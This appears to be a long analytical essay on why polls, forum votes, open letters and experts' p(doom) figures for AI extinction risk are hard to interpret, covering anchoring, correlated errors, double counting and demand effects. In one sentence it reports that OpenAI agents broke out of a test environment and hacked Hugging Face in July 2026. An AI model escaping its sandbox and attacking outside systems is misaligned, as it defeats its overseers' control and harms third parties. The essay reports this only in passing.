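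Other pollsters asked about concern. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sensibly be very concerned. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans "worry AI models will act on their own to harm people", which could describe many events far short of a catastrophe. In another YouGov survey, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race. That question covers every technology, including AI, yet the share is much lower than Quinnipiac's, perhaps partly because "will cause" is a stronger claim than "could potentially threaten".

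Adding a condition or asking about a milder outcome can also raise the share. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in October 2025 that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if developers didn't use proper safeguards. That month, 20% of YouGov's respondents called the destruction of humanity very likely. The two results are compatible because people can expect serious harm without expecting destruction, and can expect developers to use safeguards.

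Even questions that seem to describe the same event give different results. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. That is about half the share who told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. The polls were seven months apart and sampled different populations, and some people may think humanity could be destroyed without going extinct. The 25% in the title are voters who called extinction likely, a stronger claim than "could," but didn't name AI as one of their two most important issues. "Don't care" overstates their answers, since a voter can care about AI but still rank two other issues above it.

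Vague questions are more useful for tracking changes, as long as pollsters keep the wording the same. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's headline turned this into a statement about likelihood, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Quinnipiac repeated the question in September, after AI researchers had publicly warned of extinction, the figure was 53%. The warnings evidently did little to change expectations of everyday harm, though they may have changed how likely people thought extinction was.

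## Open voting: answering in view of other people's answers

The people who answered YouGov's and Quinnipiac's polls couldn't see what anyone else had said. On internet forums, people often post their estimates of the risk from AI directly below other people's, with names attached. Two forums have repeatedly used this kind of open voting. LessWrong's users discuss reasoning and the dangers of AI, and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum is for people trying to work out how to do the most good.

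### Forum forecasts and polls

In 2020 an employee of Ought, the organization behind the forecasting tool Elicit, started *Forecasting Thread Existential Risk* on LessWrong. Participants posted their probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause, meaning extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and showed how it was spread over time. They first saw an example forecast by the user Michael Aird, and could then read every forecast already posted. By late September eight people had taken part, and on average they gave a 19.3% chance of catastrophe before 2120.

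Some of those eight forecasts relied on other people's estimates, so the eight were not separate assessments of the evidence. Aird had drawn on an earlier LessWrong thread about AI timelines and on the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates. In a copy of the thread on the EA Forum, Aird warned that anyone who considered both those sources and Aird's forecast would count some of the evidence twice. Another participant started from Ord's figure of one in six and lowered it slightly. A third took a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive and multiplied it by 50%, "like those of others".

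One participant had chosen roughly 50% because well-informed people disagreed so widely. Aird replied that averaging those people's estimates would give something closer to 30%, but stayed vague about who had said what to avoid anchoring others in the thread. The participant conceded that 40% might have been better, and also suspected that people with high estimates were less willing to publish them. Aird thought people with low estimates could just as easily be the reluctant ones, since most of the audience for such estimates already takes the risk seriously.

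Ought and LessWrong later built a widget that lets readers click on a probability inside a post and hover to see who predicted what. One early user reported being "heavily anchored" by the answers already there and asked for a way to answer before seeing them. Another worried that showing names would strengthen the anchoring, because people tend to respect others' opinions. A developer added a setting to hide the answers. A comment on LessWrong's *2025 Prediction Thread* confirms that the setting still exists, but users have to find it and switch it on.

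People can also use a visible answer to influence those who read it. One user admitted beneath a set of these widgets about AI that they were tempted to understate the chance of catastrophe, because they feared that frightened people would rush into safety research and make themselves ill.

LessWrong's polls on disputed statements have the same problem. In *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement*, anyone could add a statement for others to vote on, such as that AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe without causing extinction. One voter tried hard to ignore the vote counts and the names but found it difficult, and asked the site to hide the results until they had finished. They also objected that statements added early had an unfair advantage because more people saw them.

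During the EA Forum's debate weeks, users vote by dragging their picture along a slider on the front page to a point between disagreement and agreement. According to *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026), the first debate week, in July 2024, was about whether the welfare of AI systems should be a priority for effective altruists.

An earlier version of the slider was anonymous. In a comment on *DIY Debate Week*, a member of the forum's team said the team had added names so that users would take their own votes more seriously and be curious about the votes of people they recognized. The team wanted to prompt people to "stake out their positions" more than to aggregate preferences. They thought the change had improved participation, which may well be true, but better participation doesn't make the average vote a better estimate.

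Voting under your own name can feel like declaring loyalty to a side. In *Richard Y Chappell's Quick takes*, Chappell describes feeling slightly uncomfortable on the "animal welfare" side of a debate about charitable spending, because he usually thinks of himself as more of a global health person. The EA Forum published all 564 votes from that debate with the voters' names. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.70 overall and 0.72 among the 146 voters who also commented. The published results don't include when each vote was cast, so they can't show whether late voters followed early ones.

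The organizers of the AI welfare debate recorded when people voted. Of the 558 voters, 53 moved their vote by at least a quarter of the scale during the week. They may have been persuaded by the week's essays or influenced by other people's votes. Comparing early first votes with late ones wouldn't show which, because regular users probably vote earlier than occasional visitors. The forum could find out by hiding the existing votes from a random half of users until they have voted.

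Sliders are also hard to read as probabilities. In a poll on the statement *Bioweapons are an existential risk*, one voter took the midpoint to mean a 1-in-30 chance, and thought another voter had taken it to mean either no risk or a one-in-a-million chance, which is about 33,000 times smaller. Two people who put their pictures in the same place may therefore disagree about the probability, and a newcomer who joins them may agree with neither.

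Seeing other people's responses can correct such misunderstandings. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, by the research group CaML, asked respondents for their degree of belief in each statement. One voter changed an answer considerably after learning from a comment that they had misread the question. CaML had already given the survey to a panel of 15 alignment researchers and promised to compare their answers with the forum's. Any difference could come from open voting or from the choice of panellists.

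### Why a hundred answers can be worth three

Averaging many estimates cancels out individual errors but not shared ones. Suppose each person's error has variance s², and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n errors is made up of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first doesn't. Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of independent people whose average would be equally precise, which is n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, that number is about 3.3.

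| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 100 people are worth | 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between errors in the 2020 forecasting thread was also 0.3, its eight forecasts were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Nobody knows the actual correlation, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answers. People who read the same books and talk to the same friends will share some mistakes, so the correlation was almost certainly above zero before anyone opened the thread, and open voting adds to it.

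Correlated errors also make a group look more precise than it is. The shared part of the error moves everyone's answer equally, so it doesn't show up in the spread. If s is 10 percentage points and r is 0.3, the answers of 100 people will typically have a standard deviation of about 8.4 points. An analyst who assumes the answers are independent will calculate a standard error of 0.84 points, but the true one is about 5.5.

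Early answers can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose each newcomer sees the average so far and answers halfway between that average and their own opinion. After n people have answered, the first person's share of the final average is

(1.5/2) × (2.5/3) × … × ((n − 0.5)/n)

Suppose people answer in turn, and everyone after the first gives their own opinion as much weight as the average of the earlier answers. In a group of eight, the first person's opinion then makes up 39% of the final average, when an equal share would be 12.5%. In a group of 100, it makes up 11%, while the last person's opinion makes up only 0.5%. Even if all 100 private opinions were independent, the final average would be about as precise as that of 42 people answering separately. Nobody in this example is dishonest or especially easily led.

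### Experiments with visible answers

An experiment with 144 people found that seeing others' answers can make a group agree without making it more accurate. Lorenz and three colleagues (2011) asked participants to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, answering each question five times. Between rounds, participants saw a summary of their group's answers for a third of the questions, every individual answer for another third, and nothing for the rest.

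Seeing other people's answers reduced the spread of estimates without a matching gain in accuracy, and the truth tended to end up near the edge of the group's range or outside it. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* also reports that participants became more confident as their answers converged. Both the narrow range and the confidence would have misled someone relying on the group for advice.

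Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, found that interaction made estimates more accurate. About 280 students answered 16 questions twice, the first time alone. A third of them also worked alone the second time. The others, in groups of eight to ten, saw each member's estimate and confidence and had 90 seconds to discuss their reasons in an online chat before answering again. Those who worked alone didn't improve on any question, while those who talked improved on 75% of them. When asked the height of the world's tallest building (2,723 feet), students who talked and were paid for their own accuracy reduced their median error from 1,723 feet to 1,148.

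The two results are easier to reconcile once individual accuracy is separated from group accuracy. For any set of answers,

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's mean + variance of the answers

If everyone moves towards the middle, the variance falls and the typical individual gets closer to the truth, even if the group's mean doesn't change. Gürçay and colleagues' figures are for individuals. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* also reports figures for individuals, whose median error in one estimation game fell from 11.9 to 9.8 over three rounds in groups of six. Looking at other people's estimates may therefore help a person improve their own estimate of AI risk, but a researcher who wants to average everyone's estimates may still be better off if people answer without seeing each other's.

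Gürçay and colleagues model each person's second answer as a weighted average of their first answer and the group's median, where the weight on their own answer is the share of the group they expect to outperform. Suppose someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% joins a group of ten whose median is 10%, and expects to do better than four of the others. Under the model, their second answer would be 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10%, or 6.4%. On a question about extinction, where nobody has ever had feedback, modest people will move much further toward the median than overconfident people, who will hardly move.

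In a 2013 experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor took about 100,000 comments on a news-sharing site and gave a random subset a fake first vote, either positive or negative. A fake positive vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote for the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. Other users largely corrected the fake negative votes. How good a comment is has no known correct answer, so in this respect the experiment is more like a forum poll on AI than the murder question is. But voting on a comment takes less thought than estimating a probability, so the effect on probability estimates could be smaller.

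In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) showed that influence can also improve the group's average. They randomly assigned people to a network where everyone had equal influence, a network with one central person, or a control group whose members saw nobody else's answers. Group estimates improved in the equal networks and got worse in the centralized ones.

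The average can improve because people who are badly wrong tend to revise more than people who are nearly right. Suppose the truth is 100, and three people answer 90, 110 and 250, for an average of 150. If the first two move a tenth of the way towards 150 and the third moves halfway, their new answers are 96, 114 and 200, and the average falls to about 137. If all three had moved by the same fraction, the average would still be 150.

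The gain from open voting depends on inaccurate people being more willing than accurate people to change their minds. That is plausible for calories or the height of a building, where people often have some idea of how much they know. On extinction, people who won't change their answers may have studied the subject for years, or they may have staked their careers on one answer. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using differences in how people respond to influence to get better group estimates. On AI risk, that method could give more weight to stubborn people even if they are inaccurate.

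Each vote in a forum poll counts once, but a famous user's picture may also draw far more people towards their answer than a stranger's would. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls this kind of centralization of influence the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds.

Newer work complicates the advice to avoid it. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. They found that central influence reduced errors when the first answers had a long tail of very high values, and increased errors when they didn't. A few wild answers can dominate a simple mean, and one person picked at random is unlikely to be the wildest. In their model, the group's final estimate is

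ω × (central person's first answer) + (1 − ω) × (mean of everyone's first answers)

where ω measures how much extra influence the central person has.

Estimates of AI catastrophe have a long upper tail. In the invented example of five answers (0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%), the mean was 16.2%. Suppose one of the five people becomes central, with an ω of one third. If the right figure is 1%, the group's estimate improves unless the central person is the one who said 65%. If the right figure is 20%, the estimate gets worse whoever is central. Whether influence helps therefore depends on whether the group starts out too high or too low, which is what people disagree about. Almaatouq and colleagues studied only quantities with an objective answer. Using the median would also reduce the pull of extreme answers, without giving anyone special influence.

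Convergence seems the effect most likely to carry over from these experiments, since people can move towards each other without anyone knowing the truth. It could even be stronger for questions about extinction than for trivia if less confident people take advice more readily, as some research that Gürçay and colleagues cite suggests. The gains in accuracy are much less certain to carry over.

### What a signature reveals

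A public statement with a list of signatories is an open vote on a single proposition, with no way to vote against it. The best-known example is the one-sentence statement the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its signatories, who included leading AI scientists and the heads of major AI companies, agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

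This sentence contains no probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could sincerely sign it, but so could someone who puts it at 0.1%, because that still means an expected 8 million deaths. A signature shows only that a person considers the risk high enough to justify the request and thought it worthwhile to sign.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies. They describe "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. This statement is further from a forecast of extinction than the 2023 one, because people could sign it if they want the option of slowing down but expect never to need it.

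The signatories' personal comments give varied reasons for signing, so the 1,171 signatures can't all be assumed to be votes for a high p(doom). Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and of coordinating to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic was concerned about the liberties of the free world, among other things. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted the technology to serve the public interest.

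The total is also hard to interpret without knowing how many employees were asked to sign. The 1,171 signatures would be about 78% of 1,500 employees but only about 2% of 50,000. Those who didn't sign might have disagreed, missed the email or worried about their jobs.

When people can see who has already signed a statement, more of them may sign, but each signature can become weaker evidence that the signer is worried. Suppose 400 people receive a statement about AI risk, of whom 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more and 300 put it at about 1%. If they decide privately, 80 of the first group and 120 of the second sign, so 40% of the signatories have a high estimate. If seeing their colleagues' names persuades more people to sign, so that 95 of the first group and 240 of the second do, the list grows from 200 names to 335, but only 28% of the signatories have a high estimate. In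 a company where signing is unpopular, visible names could instead shorten the list and leave only very worried people on it.

People sign statements mainly for reasons other than helping others estimate probabilities. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Whether a fact is common knowledge can matter more than the fact itself. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 researchers would publicly support a slowdown, but only if they expected at least 60 colleagues to join them. If each believes that only 20 others agree, all 80 will stay silent.

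An anonymous survey could solve that problem if the company published the result, but names add accountability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so anyone can compare his company's later conduct with the request he endorsed. Readers can also ask a named forecaster for reasons, or check whether the forecaster stands to gain from a particular answer. In *PeterSlattery's Quick takes* on the EA Forum, PeterSlattery argued for visible votes on similar grounds, saying that a community needs to understand itself to coordinate.

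Some people dislike mixing the two purposes. *Statement of Support for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* let LessWrong users publicly back a book about the danger of superintelligent AI. One commenter there accepted that mutual knowledge and coordination have value but objected to pursuing them on LessWrong, because once politics is involved, "surveys become statements of support, and nuance gets trampled".

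Organizers can get much of the benefit of openness by collecting every answer privately and then publishing them all at once, with names. This prevents participants from copying each other's answers, and readers still learn who thinks what. People who know their names will appear may still give the answer they expect their colleagues to approve of. An organizer could measure this effect by promising anonymity to a random half of the group and comparing the two sets of answers.

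## Numbers from prominent figures, and a poll before and after a talk

People who answer a survey privately may still have heard someone else's estimate beforehand. By the autumn of 2026, many people who followed AI news had read that a leading researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. If that figure anchors their answers, an anonymous survey will partly measure how widely the press reported it.

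### One post and its copies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes both men. Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. He didn't include a calculation in his post or say how far above 10% his estimate is.

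The figure appeared in headlines within a day. A user of the link-sharing site Drudge Retort reposted CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* under the same headline (lamplighter, 2026), and Slashdot relayed a BBC report as *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). All of these reports repeated one person's opinion.

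Some copies also contained mistakes. Maxwell's headline turned "more than 10%" into 10%, and the article's opening added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in Hubinger's post. *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributed the estimate to Coxon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then restated it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", perhaps by mixing Hubinger's deadline with Coxon's. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. Because these versions kept the 10% but changed the speaker, the conditions or the deadline, people who later recall the number in a survey may attach it to a different event from the one Hubinger had in mind.

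### Who else says 10%

Other prominent people have given similar figures. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a late-September Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Scribner lists estimates for a catastrophic outcome of around 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

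The day after Hubinger's post, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, about the 10% figure. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Hinton called it "not unreasonable" but said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to 凤凰网, he also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%.

Hinton can't have got his figure from Hubinger, because he had been giving similar ones for years. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), which reports an interview he gave to the *Guardian* in October 2026, traces his 10% back to 2023. In 2025, TechSpot quoted him as agreeing with Musk on 10–20%, "but that's just a wild guess". His figures have changed much less than the events they describe:

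| Date | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 10% | AI has catastrophic consequences for humanity |
| 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over |
| September 2026 | 10% | AI kills everyone, with ten years as the period under discussion |
| October 2026 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction within the next few decades |

These figures are hard to reconcile as forecasts. A takeover might leave people alive, so it should be more likely than extinction. A steady risk of 10% a decade would add up to 27% over thirty years, which is above the October range. But Hinton told the *Guardian* that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared the figure to being told that a car has a 10% chance of rolling over, which is reason enough not to get in. He was replying to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had complained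 that the number wasn't based on science or research. In August Hinton had told CNN that all such estimates were "gut feeling".

Hinton's gut feeling is still a subjective probability, and it may be better informed than most. But he uses "10%" to mean roughly that the risk is serious, so a respondent who treats the number as a measurement will give it too much weight.

### Lists of p(doom) figures

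Websites and newspapers often collect these statements into lists. Shendruk's list has five people: Sam Altman of OpenAI (above 0%), Amodei (10–25%), Musk (10–30%), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (above 80%) and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (above 95%). The mean could be anywhere from 39% to 71%, and the median from 10% to nearly 100%, because Altman's "above 0%" could mean almost any number.

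The figures on the list also refer to different events. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction, but Amodei's figure was for a catastrophic outcome, which people might survive. Some public estimates are also conditional. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, gives 50% if someone builds superintelligence. Such a list includes only well-known people willing to name a number, so it would not be a sample of expert opinion even if they all used the same definition.

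Shendruk argues that a famous expert's p(doom) is backed by reputation, not data. That is a fair objection to calling it a statistic, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, since a researcher may have good reasons that don't fit in a post. Readers who can't see those reasons have only the reputation to go by, so they can't tell how much an estimate from Hubinger, for example, should change their own.

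### Why similar figures are weak evidence of anchoring

Several researchers could say about 10% in the same month without having influenced each other. They may, for example, have been responding to the same events. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Jerusalem Post's story, public alarm began growing then, two months before Hubinger's post.

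In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes responding to both events and other people's opinions. He used to worry more about climate change, but knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. After agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, he decided to study the subject properly. He learned disturbing details about the Hugging Face hack and read a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares within 24 hours. Other people's views clearly influenced Gowers by leading him to examine the arguments, which is a better reason to change an estimate than hearing a number.

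Another explanation is selection. Nanda's estimate comes from a set of video testimonials that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected to help worried researchers speak directly to the public. Researchers who put the risk at 0.1% had little reason to take part. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 10% or more. If 10% of these worried researchers speak publicly, compared with 1% of the others, the public hears from 28 people, of whom 71% are worried. If a colleague's resignation then doubles the number of worried researchers who speak, the public hears from 48 people, of whom 83% are worried. Opinion would appear to have shifted even though nobody had changed their mind.

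Something like this may have happened in September. Irving told Reuters that it was "on me and the rest of the field to be direct", which suggests a change in willingness to speak. Selection can also work in the other direction. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers sound measured in the press but express fear privately. If so, public statements understate what insiders believe.

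Because people round, two researchers whose real estimates are 7% and 14% may both say "about 10%" without having heard of each other.

National polls can't separate these explanations either. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same events and could read the same headlines, so the difference suggests that people's politics or choice of news affected how they responded, but it doesn't show what they were responding to.

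To show anchoring, researchers would need to compare people who had heard the 10% figure with otherwise similar people who hadn't. If both groups knew the same facts about AI but the first group's estimates were closer to 10%, the figure itself would be the likely cause. The September coverage doesn't allow that comparison.

### Counting the same opinion twice

In a recorded question-and-answer session in June 2024, Hinton said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He described his public figure of 10–20% as plausible and said it "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". The remark sometimes attributed to him is therefore genuine, though he may have changed his mind since. Scribner's list gives only the 10–20% range. In a 2025 interview transcribed by Singju Post, Hinton again placed himself between other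 people's views. He called it extreme to be confident that humans will stay in control, as Yann LeCun is, or certain of extinction, as Yudkowsky is.

Moving your estimate towards those of people who disagree with you is often sensible, but it causes double counting, which means giving an opinion extra weight because it enters an average by more than one route. Suppose Alice's own estimate is 50% and Bob's is 3%. Averaging the two equally in log-odds gives 15%. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.) If Alice publishes 15%, and a reader who thinks this is her own estimate averages it with Bob's 3% in the same way, the result is 6.9%, which gives Bob's opinion three times the weight of Alice's.

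If Bob also moves halfway towards Alice, both of them publish 15%. The average is right, but the reader sees two experts agreeing exactly and can't tell that one thinks catastrophe is as likely as not and the other thinks it very unlikely. People can avoid both problems by publishing two figures, their own estimate and their estimate after allowing for what others think. Anyone combining estimates should then use only the first.

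### Why a larger survey doesn't help

Double counting does the most damage when everyone defers to the same person. Suppose every member of a group privately puts the risk at 1%, hears a famous person say 20%, and moves halfway towards that in log-odds:

log-odds(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Halfway in log-odds is the geometric mean of the two odds:

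√(1/99 × 1/4) ≈ 1/19.9

Odds of 1 to 19.9 are a probability of 4.8%, so every member reports 4.8% and so does the group. (Halfway in percentage points would be 10.5%, but log-odds are the more natural scale here because they treat going from 1% to 2% as a large change.)

Because everyone shares this shift, adding people does not reduce it. Suppose private estimates vary around 1%, with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. If everyone moves halfway to 20% in log-odds, the standard deviation falls to 1. Averaging the log-odds of 100 people then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 5.8%. With 10,000 people, the interval is 4.7% to 4.9%. The median would also approach 4.8%.

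As with partition dependence, working back to people's own views requires knowing how strong the pull was. If the famous figure is 20% and the group reports 4.8%, then:

| Weight people gave to the famous figure | Their own estimate must have been |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| 30% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 70% | 0.12% |

A survey that records only final answers can't distinguish these cases. It would help to ask respondents, after they have given their own estimates, which published ones they remember, although some may have forgotten where their number came from.

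The same estimate also moves different groups in different directions. If the XPT's superforecasters moved halfway in log-odds towards 10%, their median for extinction by 2100 would rise from 0.38% to 2.0%. The same shift would take someone who started at 24% down to 16%. A prominent figure's estimate of 10% would therefore make groups with very different views look more alike.

Some elicitations give participants such numbers directly, as the XPT did by including earlier expert estimates, where these existed, in its background material. The estimates may have been useful evidence, but the tournament's figures are therefore not fully independent of older surveys, and agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it appears. Superforecasters and AI experts both received the material, so it is unlikely to have created the gap between their forecasts, though it may have narrowed it.

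### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A prominent person usually gives arguments along with a number. In March 2026 the physicist Greg Kestin surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

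Attendees answered the same questions anonymously on their phones before and after the talk. The first was ESPAI's main extinction question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The seven options were under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Of roughly 180 people present, 129 answered before the talk and 113 answered after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the 89 who answered both times.

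Their median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%, the midpoints of the two bands. This makes the change look larger than it was for most people. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose by only 6.4 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The share of participants who were very or completely confident in their answers also rose, from 17% to 28%. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

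People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing at all.) Persuasion by argument would produce this pattern, because newcomers have more to learn from a talk. They also have less reason to trust their first answer, so anchoring on the speaker's view would produce the same pattern. The decline among experts comes from two people.

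Attendees reported their earlier exposure only after the event. Someone who found the talk surprising may have concluded that they hadn't known much beforehand, while someone who found it unconvincing may have felt that they had heard it all before. This could have created part of the pattern. Asking at the start would have prevented this.

### What the Harvard poll can't separate

The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. This compares two hypotheses about the people who changed their answers: that each was equally likely to move up or down, and that the chance of moving up was 29/35, the proportion observed. The ratio is

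(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

So the shift was very unlikely to be random. But the calculation doesn't show why people moved up. They may have found the arguments convincing or been swayed by a confident expert. They may also have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. The paper acknowledges that there may have been social pressure, which it says anonymity reduces but can't eliminate.

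People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and the paper treats this as evidence that their beliefs really changed. This is weak evidence because someone who wanted to please the speaker could easily report both a higher estimate and more confidence.

The poll had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk on something else. The audience was also self-selected, so the results don't show how other people would respond. Forty people who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the final questions, the results may overstate the shift.

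The answer bands may have contributed to the high starting point. A person who picked one of the seven options at random would give a midpoint of 50% on average, close to the 50.5% that the audience gave before the talk. Partition dependence would produce this result in an audience with no firm opinion, though the match may be a coincidence.

### An argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a test that did include a control. AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main one. Participants gave the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a probability again. AI Impacts introduced all eleven as arguments that AI might threaten humanity, but the control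 was an argument that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The music argument was among the three worst at raising estimates, but it still changed some people's answers, and participants rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts concluded that overall the music argument "looked a lot like other arguments".

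Some of this change must be noise. People using a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. But noise doesn't explain why people found an irrelevant argument compelling. Many were probably being polite, or assumed that anything introduced as an argument for danger must be one. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

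People will change their answers and report being persuaded even when they have read nothing relevant, so the arguments may not account for all of the change at Harvard. Demand effects could also be stronger at a live event than in an online survey, because the speaker is in the room and the rest of the audience may be nodding.

About the same share of people changed their answers in both polls, 39% at Harvard and 35% in the AI Impacts survey. But at Harvard almost five times as many people raised their answers as lowered them, while in the AI Impacts survey the two groups were nearly equal. Noise alone therefore can't explain the Harvard result. An hour of discussion may persuade more people than a short text, or it may put more pressure on them to agree. AI Impacts doesn't report the average change for the music argument, so it can't be subtracted from Harvard's 6.4 points. Even if it could,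 the audiences were too different for the result to mean much.

Counterarguments made a large difference online. In the first round of the AI Impacts survey, each argument had objections listed beneath it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. Estimates rose overall in the rounds without objections. Kestin also raised objections at Harvard, but Soares could answer them. One reader of the AI Impacts post suggested testing the effect of such answers by printing a reply below each objection.

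Organizers could find out how much of the Harvard shift was a demand effect by giving a random half of the audience the second survey just before the talk, a short wait after the first. Any change in that half would come from answering twice. They could also survey everyone again a month later through an anonymous link, when the pressure to please a speaker should have faded but a good argument might still be convincing.

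### Does a famous number move experts?

The AI Impacts survey also includes the closest thing to a test of how an expert's number affects people's estimates. One of its arguments was that experts give human extinction substantial credence, "e.g. 5%". This argument did worse at raising estimates than any other, including the one about music. A reader pointed out that participants had started with a much higher median (11%) and mean (24%), and may have moved down towards the 5%.

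That is what anchoring predicts, but the evidence is weak. The 500 people were divided among eleven arguments, or about 45 for each, so if 20% of a group moved up, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. The participants may also have disliked being asked to defer to experts. The argument cited experts in general, and its readers were members of the public.

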